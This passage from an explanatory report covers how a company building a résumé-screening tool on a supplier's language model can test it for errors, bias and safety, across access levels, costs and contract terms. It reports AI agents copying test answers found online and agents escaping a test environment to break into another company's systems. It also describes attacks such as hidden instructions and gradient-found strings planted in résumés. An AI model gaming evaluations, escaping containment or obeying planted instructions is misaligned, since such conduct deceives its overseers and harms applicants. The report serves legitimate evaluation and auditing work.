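The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 300 applications per group, the company would miss this gap about five times out of six, so "we tested for bias and found no significant difference" would be true but almost no evidence that the gap is absent.

The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.85, so the gap would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but 300 of every 10,000 applicants in the second group would still lose an interview because of it. In the earlier example of unequal spreads, 100 résumés per group were enough because the difference was large and the company compared raw scores, which carry more information than a pass or a fail.

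Using pairs of résumés that differ in a single detail, as in the graduation-year test, can also reduce the number needed. Suppose 4% of the pairs pass only with the first version and 1% only with the second. The gap is again three percentage points, but about 430 pairs are enough to detect it with the same significance and power, because each résumé is compared with a nearly identical copy. However, pairs reveal only the effect of the detail that changed, so a model that undervalues the kind of job one group tends to hold would still pass the test.

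The company can reuse a developer's matched résumés to test its own product, but it can't reuse the developer's results. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to state "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" the system is intended for (quoted in Schnurr). The language model was not intended for any particular people when its developer tested it.

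### Why a result changes inside the product

Research on hiring shows how much a test's setting can affect its results. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove a model's demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with details that a real hiring tool might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Racial and gender biases appeared in open models and in commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the 12% figure is dated, but the problem with the test design remains. A developer that ran the simple version could honestly report no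 bias, and a company using the model to screen candidates would then add the kind of detail that brought the bias back.

The form of the task also affects how much bias a model shows. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained details that were irrelevant to the job but hinted at the applicant's background. In one set-up, the model chose between a résumé with such details and a neutral version, and an unbiased model would choose each half the time. In the other, the model scored 41 résumés for the same job, which should all have tied for the top score. On average, the models' results were further from the ideal when they scored résumés than when they compared them. The models also tended to show more bias when they had to give reasons.

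The screening product asks its model for both a score and an explanation. If the developer had tested for bias only with head-to-head comparisons and no explanations, its figures would probably make the product look less biased than it is. The ideal result differs between the two set-ups, so a model's distance from the ideal in one is only roughly comparable to its distance in the other. *Small Changes, Big Impact* also found no clear relationship between bias and a model's size or family, so the screening company can't count on reducing bias by paying for a larger model.

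Filters and tools change the results in ways the developer could not measure. The step that removes names might also remove the name of a women's college, along with the degree an applicant earned there. A safety filter at the cloud host might block a résumé from someone who worked at a sexual health clinic. If the product can search the web, the model also reads pages that no test included.

Errors also accumulate across components, so only a test of the whole product can measure its actual error rate. If the parser garbles 2% of résumés and the model misreads 1% of the clean ones, the product gets 2% + 98% × 1% = 2.98% wrong. A chain of five components that each work 99% of the time gets 4.9% wrong, even though every supplier can truthfully report 99% accuracy. This calculation assumes that the components fail independently and that no later step corrects an earlier one. A real product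 can do better if a recruiter spots a garbled résumé, or worse if the parser's successes include slightly disordered text that makes the model err more often.

### What gets lost between companies

Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens to explanations of a decision as they pass along a supply chain. In their example, an employer has to explain why a hiring tool gave an applicant a certain score, but each company in the chain can examine only its own component. So each company varies its component's inputs slightly, records how the output changes and fits a straight-line approximation. It then uses the chain rule from calculus to combine this approximation with the explanations it received from its suppliers, and passes the result on.

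Each approximation contains some error, and the errors compound. For a single line of *d* companies, Hopkins and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most:

*C*ᵈ⁻¹ × *e* + *K* × (1 + *C* + *C*² + … + *C*ᵈ⁻²)

Here *e* is the squared error in the first company's explanation, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the components and on how much error each company adds. When *C* is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If *C* were 2, for example, the starting error could double with each company the explanation passed through, not counting any errors those companies added.

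They then simulated the process with small neural networks, in chains of different lengths and with different numbers of suppliers at each step. They ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each and compared the passed-along explanation with one that a company with access to the entire chain could produce. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain got longer or had more suppliers at each step. A person who followed the passed-along version would also have to change more to reverse the decision. For example, a rejected applicant might get a qualification that wouldn't have helped much.

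The experiment used tiny networks and artificial data, and it concerned explanations rather than error rates, so the screening company can't use it to estimate how fast a language model's test results lose their value. It does suggest that when the company has to explain a rejection, it should vary the résumé and see how the final score changes, rather than combine explanations from its suppliers. This can take hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, which costs money if the supplier charges per query.

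Hopkins and colleagues also studied how the developer's choices in training limit what a downstream company can do. Their models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. The background, land or water, stood in for a protected characteristic such as race or sex, because it should not influence the answer but often matches the type of bird. They trained base models with penalties for unfairness of different strengths, then applied separate penalties when fine-tuning them. They repeated this for three definitions of fairness and trained over 10,000 models in total.

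The more strongly the base model had been trained for fairness, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was in the fine-tuned model. The definition of fairness used for the base model also made more difference than the one used in fine-tuning. According to the mathematical analysis, fine-tuning can undo the base model's fairness, but only by setting back the downstream company's other goals. A screening company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the developer's fairness result, and the training behind that result may make the company's own target harder to reach.

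These were small image classifiers, and Hopkins and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each, which gives the downstream company less freedom to change the model than fine-tuning usually does. The effect on a language model could be much weaker. It would still make sense for the company to ask which definition of fairness the developer trained for, since equalising pass rates is a different choice from equalising false positives (here, unsuitable applicants who pass).

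### What fine-tuning does to earlier safety results

If the screening company fine-tunes a model on résumés that recruiters have graded, the developer's test results are for a model the company no longer uses. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave an early and influential demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two widely used models of the time, on ordinary collections of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. Before and after, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. These are the shares that received the worst rating:

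| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of safe refusals into the Alpaca fine-tuning data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses dropped from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

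Both models are now obsolete, but later work has found similar effects in newer ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on the same two collections and saved 150 versions during training. They tested these versions with 440 unsafe requests, and the models complied more often after fine-tuning in every case. When they fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the new material rather than the training process.

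The measurement was also unstable. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending only on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the order of events in training. A company that fine-tunes once and tests once could get a score at either end of that range without knowing which end it was.

The same laboratory, at the National Research Council of Canada, later got less uniform results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets, most of which had answers a computer could check, such as school mathematics and science questions. They sent each version 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources. Safety generally declined during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful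 on average than at the start. The two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth was safer.

Part of the apparent harm came from the automatic judge. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered unsafe requests the same way. The judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. A screening company that trains its model to return only a number could get the same false alarm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the choice of test questions or judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

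Studies of models for particular professions have had equally mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with medical versions built from them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3 did worse than the original on every safety measure in the study. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models had become consistently safer while three others had become less safe.

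The broadest of these studies, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), found similar results across 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes produced large changes in safety, and a model often improved on one safety test while getting worse on another. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that fine-tuning has made a model less safe, but it can't predict the change from the original model's results either, so it has to test the fine-tuned model itself.

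Two findings are especially relevant to a company that works with résumés. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports on models fine-tuned on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service's customer support. Fine-tuning reduced the average rate of strong refusals to unsafe requests from 42.6% to single digits. The decline was worst when the messages still contained personal information, and résumés contain a lot of it. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers nine languages and finds that the effect on safety depends on the languages used for both training and testing. In some settings, compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold. A company that fine-tunes on German résumés would need to test in German and in any other language its applicants use.

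A fine-tuned model can get better at its main task and still become less safe. *SPQR* (2025) describes cases where the quality of a model's output held steady or improved after fine-tuning while harmful behaviour returned. The screening company might see its model agree more often with recruiters and conclude that the fine-tuning had worked, without checking for harmful behaviour. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that a downstream developer may be unable to identify the risks of its own changes if it lacks information about the original model.

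Most of these studies measure whether a model refuses dangerous or offensive requests, which few applicants will make to a hiring tool. The screening company cares more about whether the model ignores instructions hidden in a résumé and treats groups alike. The evidence that fine-tuning weakens those behaviours is indirect. Like refusals, however, they come from training that later training can alter, and the bird experiment gives some reason to worry about fairness. The company should run the developer's relevant tests on the original and fine-tuned models under identical conditions, repeat them several times, and read some of the answers instead of trusting the judge's totals.

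### What a usable test report states

None of this works if the developer supplies only a percentage. For the misreading test, a report that the screening company could use might look like this:

| Item | What the report states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model tested, and whether the developer had fine-tuned it | Release of 3 March, no fine-tuning |
| Settings | Instructions, tools, filters and randomness setting, with the number of runs | Full instructions attached; no tools or filters; lowest randomness; three runs |
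| Sample | Number, source and kinds of document; what counted as an error and who judged it | 5,000 single-column English résumés from volunteers; any wrong job, date or qualification; two human markers |
| Uncertainty | Raw counts, a confidence interval and the variation between runs | 50 misread, or 1.0%; 95% interval 0.8% to 1.3%; 48 to 53 misread per run |
| Known gaps | What the developer did not test, and where it saw failures | No two-column, scanned or non-English résumés; most errors involved overlapping jobs |

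Raw counts are easy to leave out, but without them a company can't tell how precise an error rate is. A developer that found two errors in 200 documents would also report 1%, but the confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 3.6%. Over 80,000 applications, that means roughly 200 to 2,900 misread documents a year, whereas the larger test narrows the range to about 600 to 1,050.

If a program marked the answers, the report should include the program's name and how often it agrees with human markers. Fraser and colleagues used a marking program whose makers had reported 81% agreement. That may be good enough to rank models, but not to support a claim about a difference of one or two percentage points. A report on bias should also include each group's result and size, since an overall average could hide a group with only 40 test résumés.

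The "known gaps" entry should distinguish what the developer didn't test from what it tested without finding a problem. In the second case, the company also needs the number of attempts so that it can apply the rule of three. If 20 attempts to fool the model with hidden instructions all fail, this rule (3/*n*) gives a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the success rate of similar attacks, but real attackers can choose more effective attacks.

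The report should also be easy to match to the model the company is running, because an update can make the results out of date. Wang and colleagues propose a *unified model record*, a file that software can read, which lists a model's version number, its test results, and links to the models it was built from. They had published more than 50 such records by late 2024. The screening company's software could use a record like this to compare the tested version with the running one each morning and alert someone if they differed.

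A developer that won't release its test documents might still agree to describe the ones the model got wrong. For example, if the model misread 50 résumés and 30 of them listed two jobs held at the same time, a company building a résumé-screening product on the model would know to include résumés like those in the next 300 it tests.

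## Giving downstream developers access to the model for testing

A test report covers only what the model developer chose to test. To learn anything else, the screening company has to test the model itself, and the tests it can run depend on its *model access*, meaning what the developer lets it do with the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out which tests each level of access allows. The paper is about outside auditors, but the same technical limits apply to a customer. In the paper's terms, access is *black-box* when the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, *white-box* when the tester can see and change everything inside the model, and *grey-box* when it is somewhere in between.

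| Access | Tests it makes possible | What the company still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an API | Error rates, pass rates by group, paired résumés, hand-written attacks | See how close a verdict was, or separate the model from the supplier's filters |
| Output probabilities | Detecting small shifts in a verdict from a single query | Change the model or look inside it |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Checking how the model behaves after further training | See what the training changed inside the model |
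| Logs | Reconstructing past decisions, measuring actual pass rates | Learn what the model would have done with a different input |
| Supervised inspection | Potentially any test, within agreed limits | Repeat the tests at will inside its own product |
| Weights | Any test on the model, on a version that stays the same | Learn what data and methods went into it |

### Queries through an API

Query access is enough for nearly every test described so far, including counting misread résumés and comparing pass rates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for a useful audit, partly because the results show how the system behaves.

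For fairness tests, seeing a model's internals seems to add little to what developers can learn by querying it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups' average predictions. They then trained other networks to estimate each gap from a limited number of queries and a limited view of the classifier's internal values. More queries, up to 100, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating network was reasonably large. A view of the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information. This explanation should also hold for language models, although the classifiers were far simpler, with five inputs each.

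Queries can also reveal faults that nobody told the tester to look for. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for patients with a particular combination of conditions. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a run typically took 16 minutes. It also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the problems that failed were real but too small to count, and 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model.

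A screening company could use an AI tester on its product in the same way, provided that the company checked each report. The company's job would be harder than Liu and Yang's, because their models took 25 fixed inputs and returned a number, and they could request predictions for any number of patients without paying for each one.

Vulnerability to attacks is harder to test with queries alone. A company can use a random sample of résumés to put an upper bound on the error rate for similar résumés, but it learns little about how the model would handle a résumé designed to fool it. The company can write attacks by hand, or develop them on a model whose weights it has and then try them on its product. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models.

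The company's queries also pass through any filters the supplier has placed around the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, many queries about biology or cybersecurity go to less capable models. If the filters flagged the résumés of virologists or network security engineers, a fairness test would be comparing scores from different models. Customers who use the API have to configure this fallback themselves, so the screening company should check its settings and record which model answered each query.

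A customer also cannot easily tell from a model's outputs whether they are genuine. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the developer of a classifier sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Detectors given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries, and improved only with access to the classifier's internals.

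### Output probabilities

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose changing the graduation year on a résumé lowers the probability that a yes-or-no hiring model answers "yes" from 70% to 60%. At the lowest randomness setting, the model outputs "yes" for both versions, so a test that compares only the answers won't detect the change. If the API returns the probabilities, the developer can detect it with one query per version.

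Without them, the company could turn up the randomness and ask the same question repeatedly. By the sample-size formula used earlier for pass rates, it would need about 350 answers for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 350

Not every API returns probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer reports that turning reasoning off made them available, but that requesting output in a fixed format removed them again. A screening product usually needs a fixed format so that its software can read the score. These complaints concern older models, so the company should check the one it plans to use. Even if a reasoning model did return probabilities, the one for its final verdict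 would be less informative, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model outputs it.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to fine-tune models so that they can check whether harmful abilities return. The screening company also needs this access if it plans to sell a fine-tuned model, because it has to make the model before it can test it. Fine-tuning through an API lets the company run the same résumés through the original and fine-tuned models, but doesn't let it see what changed inside the model.

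OpenAI is reducing this kind of access. Its *Deprecations* page states that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and that even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has also scheduled its Evals platform, a service for running tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and points customers to Promptfoo instead. Customers will lose some convenience but can still test through the ordinary API.

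### Logs

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a company that deploys someone else's model usually has the logs of its real use, the prompts and a trace of any tools the model used, but not the weights or the training data. The paper calls this grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals. A contract that promises "grey-box access" should therefore list exactly what the customer will get.

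With its own logs, the screening company can measure actual pass rates, check what text the model received before rejecting an applicant, and rerun last month's applications on a new version. It shouldn't rely on the supplier's copy, because a rejected applicant may complain long after the supplier's retention period ends. By default, Anthropic retains data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

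Logs matter more when the model is an *agent*, which takes many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents built on nine models through nine sets of tasks, then used a language model to search the logs. In eight cases an agent had found the answers to the test online instead of working them out. Other agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A score based on the final answer would count the copied answers as successes and the wrong bookings as ordinary failures. Similarly, a screening agent might read an applicant's social media page and then give a plausible score, and only the log would show the recruiter that it had read the page.

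### Inspection on the developer's premises

A developer that won't release its model might let testers examine it in a secure room at its own offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. They also describe a remote version, *de facto white-box* access, in which testers can run any analysis through an API but can't copy the weights. This is hard to secure because some combinations of internal values would let a tester reconstruct the weights.

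Testers who can see a model's internals can look for evidence that outputs alone don't provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If a classifier trained on the model's internal values can't predict a user's politics, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to them. The screening company could ask for the same test with applicants' ages. If the classifier could predict age, that would be weaker evidence of bias, since a model may register an applicant's age without letting it affect the score.

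Such tools can also fail on cases unlike the ones they were built on. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four language models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than those trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to internals (0.90). But the scores of detectors with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

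Outside investigators can work at a developer's offices and still get limited access. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside assessors often get only API access, at the developer's discretion, and that deeper access is very limited. A small screening company is unlikely to get more access by itself, though several customers could jointly pay for an auditor. Even then, the auditor would examine the model separately from the company's product, and the company would still have to test that product each time it changed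 the instructions or the cut-off.

### The weights

A company with the weights can run any test that its staff and computers can handle. It can calculate how a slight change to each part of the input would affect the output, then use the results (the *gradient*) to search for an input that makes the model fail. This is much more efficient than guessing. Text complicates the search, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around that. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. A job applicant could hide such a string in a résumé in white text.

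The weights may add little to other tests. Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra examine two of their neural networks with the weights available, and its description was hardly more accurate than with queries alone (R² of 0.951 against 0.947). The networks were very small, but the result agrees with what Goyal and colleagues found for fairness. For the screening company, the main benefits of having the weights would be better attack tests, a version that never changes without warning, and no charge per query.

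### Engler's case for handing over the model

In November 2022, Engler proposed making this highest level of access compulsory for high-risk uses. A developer that wanted to sell a model for use in hiring, medicine, education or financial services would have to transfer the model itself, by sale or lease, along with documentation of the data and the training process. The rule would cover every pre-trained model used for such purposes, so lawmakers would not need to define "general-purpose AI".

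Engler expected two main benefits. The downstream developer could test the model without limit inside its finished product, where the model's behaviour matters. And because the downstream developer would have what it needed to judge the model, the law could place all the duties on it instead of dividing them between companies. A regulator investigating the hiring tool would then deal only with the screening company.

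The first benefit is real, although the company would have to pay for its own computers. The second is doubtful, because the screening company may use the weights to find a fault but lack the training data or expertise to repair it. Hopkins and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs also suggested that the original training can limit what later fine-tuning achieves. If the law held only the screening company responsible, the model developer would have less reason to fix the fault at its source, where one repair would help every customer.

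### Objections to transferring the model

Engler acknowledged that developers may prefer an API for commercial reasons, because it lets them keep charging for access and keep tight control of their intellectual property, but thought lawmakers shouldn't defer to this when so much is at stake for the people affected. That is a reasonable answer to a developer that merely prefers to charge per query, but it is less convincing when the developer's main asset is the model, because a customer with the weights could copy it.

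Sharing the weights also increases the risk of theft. Each transfer creates another copy to protect, and a thief needs only the least secure one. A screening company with 30 employees probably can't guard the weights as well as the model's developer does, and ending a lease won't recover a stolen file. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that giving outside evaluators deeper access similarly increases the risk of leaks and reverse engineering, which controlled APIs or on-site work can reduce.

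Someone could also misuse a transferred model. Engler, writing about models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, conceded that his proposal would probably make deepfakes, harassment and disinformation "mildly worse". Anthropic now warns that Fable 5.2's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough for people to misuse them for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons. Anthropic's safeguards include rerouting some queries, which anyone running the weights on their own computers could skip. "Mildly" therefore no longer seems right for the most capable models. But a screening product may not need such a capable model, and a developer could transfer a smaller one with much less risk.

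Many downstream developers would also struggle to use the weights if they received them. A small company may have nobody who can run a gradient-based attack or interpret a model's internal values. To that company, a set of matched résumés and permission to run them through the model cheaply would probably be more useful than the weights.

In Engler's later Brookings commentary, the middle course is fuller and cheaper testing through the API. The developer could provide a limited number of free test queries, output probabilities, notice of the exact model version, and a test mode in which the customer can turn the developer's filters on and off. Goyal and colleagues' results can help in negotiating these terms. A developer that refuses to reveal the model's internals could offer more queries instead. This should work well for a fairness test, but it would not work for checking whether the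 developer's answers are genuine, because extra queries made no difference there without some access to the internals.

### Does paying by the query discourage testing?

Engler gave price as one reason to prefer a transfer. Charging by the amount of data, he wrote, "strongly discourages" extensive and routine testing. The fairness test from the previous section gives a way to check this. It needs 2,600 applications per group, or 5,200 in all. If the company runs it five times to see how much the results vary, and each query uses 3,000 tokens, the total is:

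5,200 × 5 × 3,000 = 78 million tokens

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the price depends on how many of each are used. The table assumes 2,800 input tokens for the instructions, job description and résumé, and 200 output tokens for the score and explanation. The prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing* page as of September 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page in October, and the Fable 5.2 page in November.

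| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $198 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $395 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $988 |

Both companies offer a 50% discount for *batch* jobs, which don't return results immediately. A fairness test can usually be run this way, which would cut the cost on Opus 5.5 to $198. But if GPT-6 Astra used another 2,000 tokens per query to reason and OpenAI billed them as output, the test would cost about $3,600. Even that is probably much less than the cost of assembling 5,200 suitable résumés, so price is a weak reason never to run the test.

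Engler's point is stronger for routine testing. On Opus 5.5, screening 100,000 real applications a year would cost about $1,520 at the same number of tokens each. Running the fairness test every month would cost about $4,740 a year, three times as much as the screening itself. Varying a résumé 1,000 times to find out why the model rejected it would cost about $15. A company could afford that for a few complaints, but doing so for 1,000 rejected applicants would cost about $15,000.

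Agents cost far more to test, since one task can take dozens of queries. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or almost $2 per run. The average cost of evaluating one agent ranged from $13 on the cheapest set of tasks to over $450 on the most expensive, which involved navigating websites. Although the research team was large and had free credits from OpenAI, it did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that set because it estimated that doing so would cost about $20,000.

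*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports, from the leaderboard's costs, a median of $0.92 for one web navigation task and $5.37 per task for the most expensive agent. If the screening product were an agent that researched each applicant online at those rates, the 26,000 runs in the fairness test would cost between about $24,000 and $140,000. Prices have fallen since those figures were collected in 2025. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1. But newer agents may take more steps, which would offset some of the saving.

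Ndzomga also found that using only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked agents in nearly the same order. But small subsets predicted the agents' actual scores much less well, especially when new agents used different software around the model. The screening company could use this shortcut to choose between two suppliers, but it needs the full sample to estimate an error rate or a gap between groups.

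### Whether the terms of service allow the test

A supplier's terms of service can forbid a test that the API makes technically possible. Suppliers have some reason to be cautious because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, people can use ordinary API access to extract training data, bypass a model's safeguards or train a competing model on its answers. When a customer sends 500 résumés with hidden instructions, the supplier's monitoring software may not distinguish the test from an attack. If the supplier suspended the account, the customer's live product might also stop working.

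Before testing, the screening company should check the model developer's terms for rules on bypassing safeguards, reverse engineering, high volumes of automated queries and publishing benchmark results. A ban on publication might still allow private testing, but it could prevent the company from showing the results to an employer that wants to see them before buying. If the company buys access to the model through a cloud host, it has to read the host's terms too.

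Where the terms are unclear, the company should get written permission that names the account, the dates and the kinds of attack, and run the tests from a separate account if the supplier allows it. Anthropic has verification programmes that adjust its safeguards for security and life sciences teams when the safeguards obstruct legitimate work. A company that wants to test a hiring tool fits neither category, so it would have to negotiate. Suppliers could remove the need for this by stating in their standard terms that customers may attack their own products in good faith. That would cost suppliers much less than providing free queries.

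### Open-weight models

Some developers already publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, used their lie detectors on open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A screening company that chooses an open model gets much of what Engler wanted without a new law or a special agreement.

A company that downloads a model also controls which version it runs. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights behind the same API address without notice, and that services reselling many companies' models could supply differently compressed versions under one name. Compression saves computing power but can change the output. A company that tests a downloaded copy and then runs its product on someone else's hosted copy may be selling a different model from the one it tested.

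A company that runs its own copy of the model has to pay for the computers and the people who maintain them. If it already has machines for the live product, it can run tests overnight at little extra cost. It is also responsible for the filters and security that a hosted service might have provided.

The weights don't show how the developer made the model. Casper and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box* access for being given information such as the training data, source code, methods and the developer's own test results. The screening company can measure how well a downloaded model reads Portuguese résumés, but it can't look up how much Portuguese was in the training data. It also can't directly check whether the developer trained the model on the published résumés that the company plans to use as a test.

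Access to the training data may matter as much as access to the weights. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team limited to the API did not. Since the successful team had both, the exercise doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

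A company that downloads a model may have no contract with the model's developer and nobody to ask about the training data, so it should check what the developer has published about that data before choosing the model.

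## Reporting failures and changes after release

A test shows how a product behaved on the day of the test. Afterwards the developer may update the model, the cloud host may change its servers, and applicants may start sending a kind of résumé that nobody tried. This is why Engler asked model developers to share operational results as well as test results. For the screening company, these would include:

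| Information | Example | Who tends to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | The model ignores the second page of some résumés | Customers |
| Incidents in other products | A lender using the same model finds that it confuses foreign date formats | The other customer |
| Usage patterns | Few of the developer's customers use the model to judge people | Model developer or cloud host |
| Vulnerabilities | A hidden sentence in a document reliably raises its score | Security researchers or model developer |
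| Updates | A new version, filter or server setting | Model developer or cloud host |
| Retirements | The date on which the model will stop answering | Model developer |

### When push works and when pull works

Notifying customers without waiting for them to ask suits model retirements and confirmed faults as well as updates. In August 2025, Anthropic was sending some customers' short requests to servers set up for very long documents, which no customer would have thought to ask about.

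A developer can also send too many notices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how participants can get so many notices without context that they can't pick out the important ones, and how a warning can miss the people who need it because nobody is responsible for receiving it. The forum is concerned with the most serious risks from the most advanced models, but a small software company has the same problems. It could register the model version, host and features it uses with the developer, along with a shared email address that still works when an employee leaves. The developer could then send it only the notices that apply.

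The developer also has to announce an update early enough for the customer to test the new version. If checking one résumé by hand takes ten minutes, checking a sample of 300 takes one person 50 hours, more than a working week. The screening company would probably need about two weeks with access to both versions.

With pull, the company can ask the developer whether anyone else has reported trouble with two-column résumés. After receiving notice of a fault, it can also ask whether the fault could have affected particular applications. A public change log falls between push and pull, since the developer publishes it without being asked but customers have to check it. These logs cover intended changes, so they are little help with accidental ones.

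### What the developer sees and what the customer sees

A model developer can recognise faults that look like isolated errors to each of its customers. Suppose a model overlooks a qualification in one of every 5,000 résumés. A company that screens 100,000 applications a year would have 20 such cases. If people noticed one in ten, the company would hear of two a year and probably dismiss them. If 300 such companies passed on what they heard, the developer would get 600 reports a year and could look for what the résumés had in common. It could also check whether the reports came mostly from customers of one cloud host.

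The developer would struggle to find these cases without the reports. A score of 58 with the comment "limited relevant experience" looks normal in a log unless the reader knows that the applicant had that experience. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggests a similar division of work: companies that deploy applications may be well placed to collect information on how people use them, and model developers may be better placed to combine and share it.

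### A teddy bear built on GPT-4o

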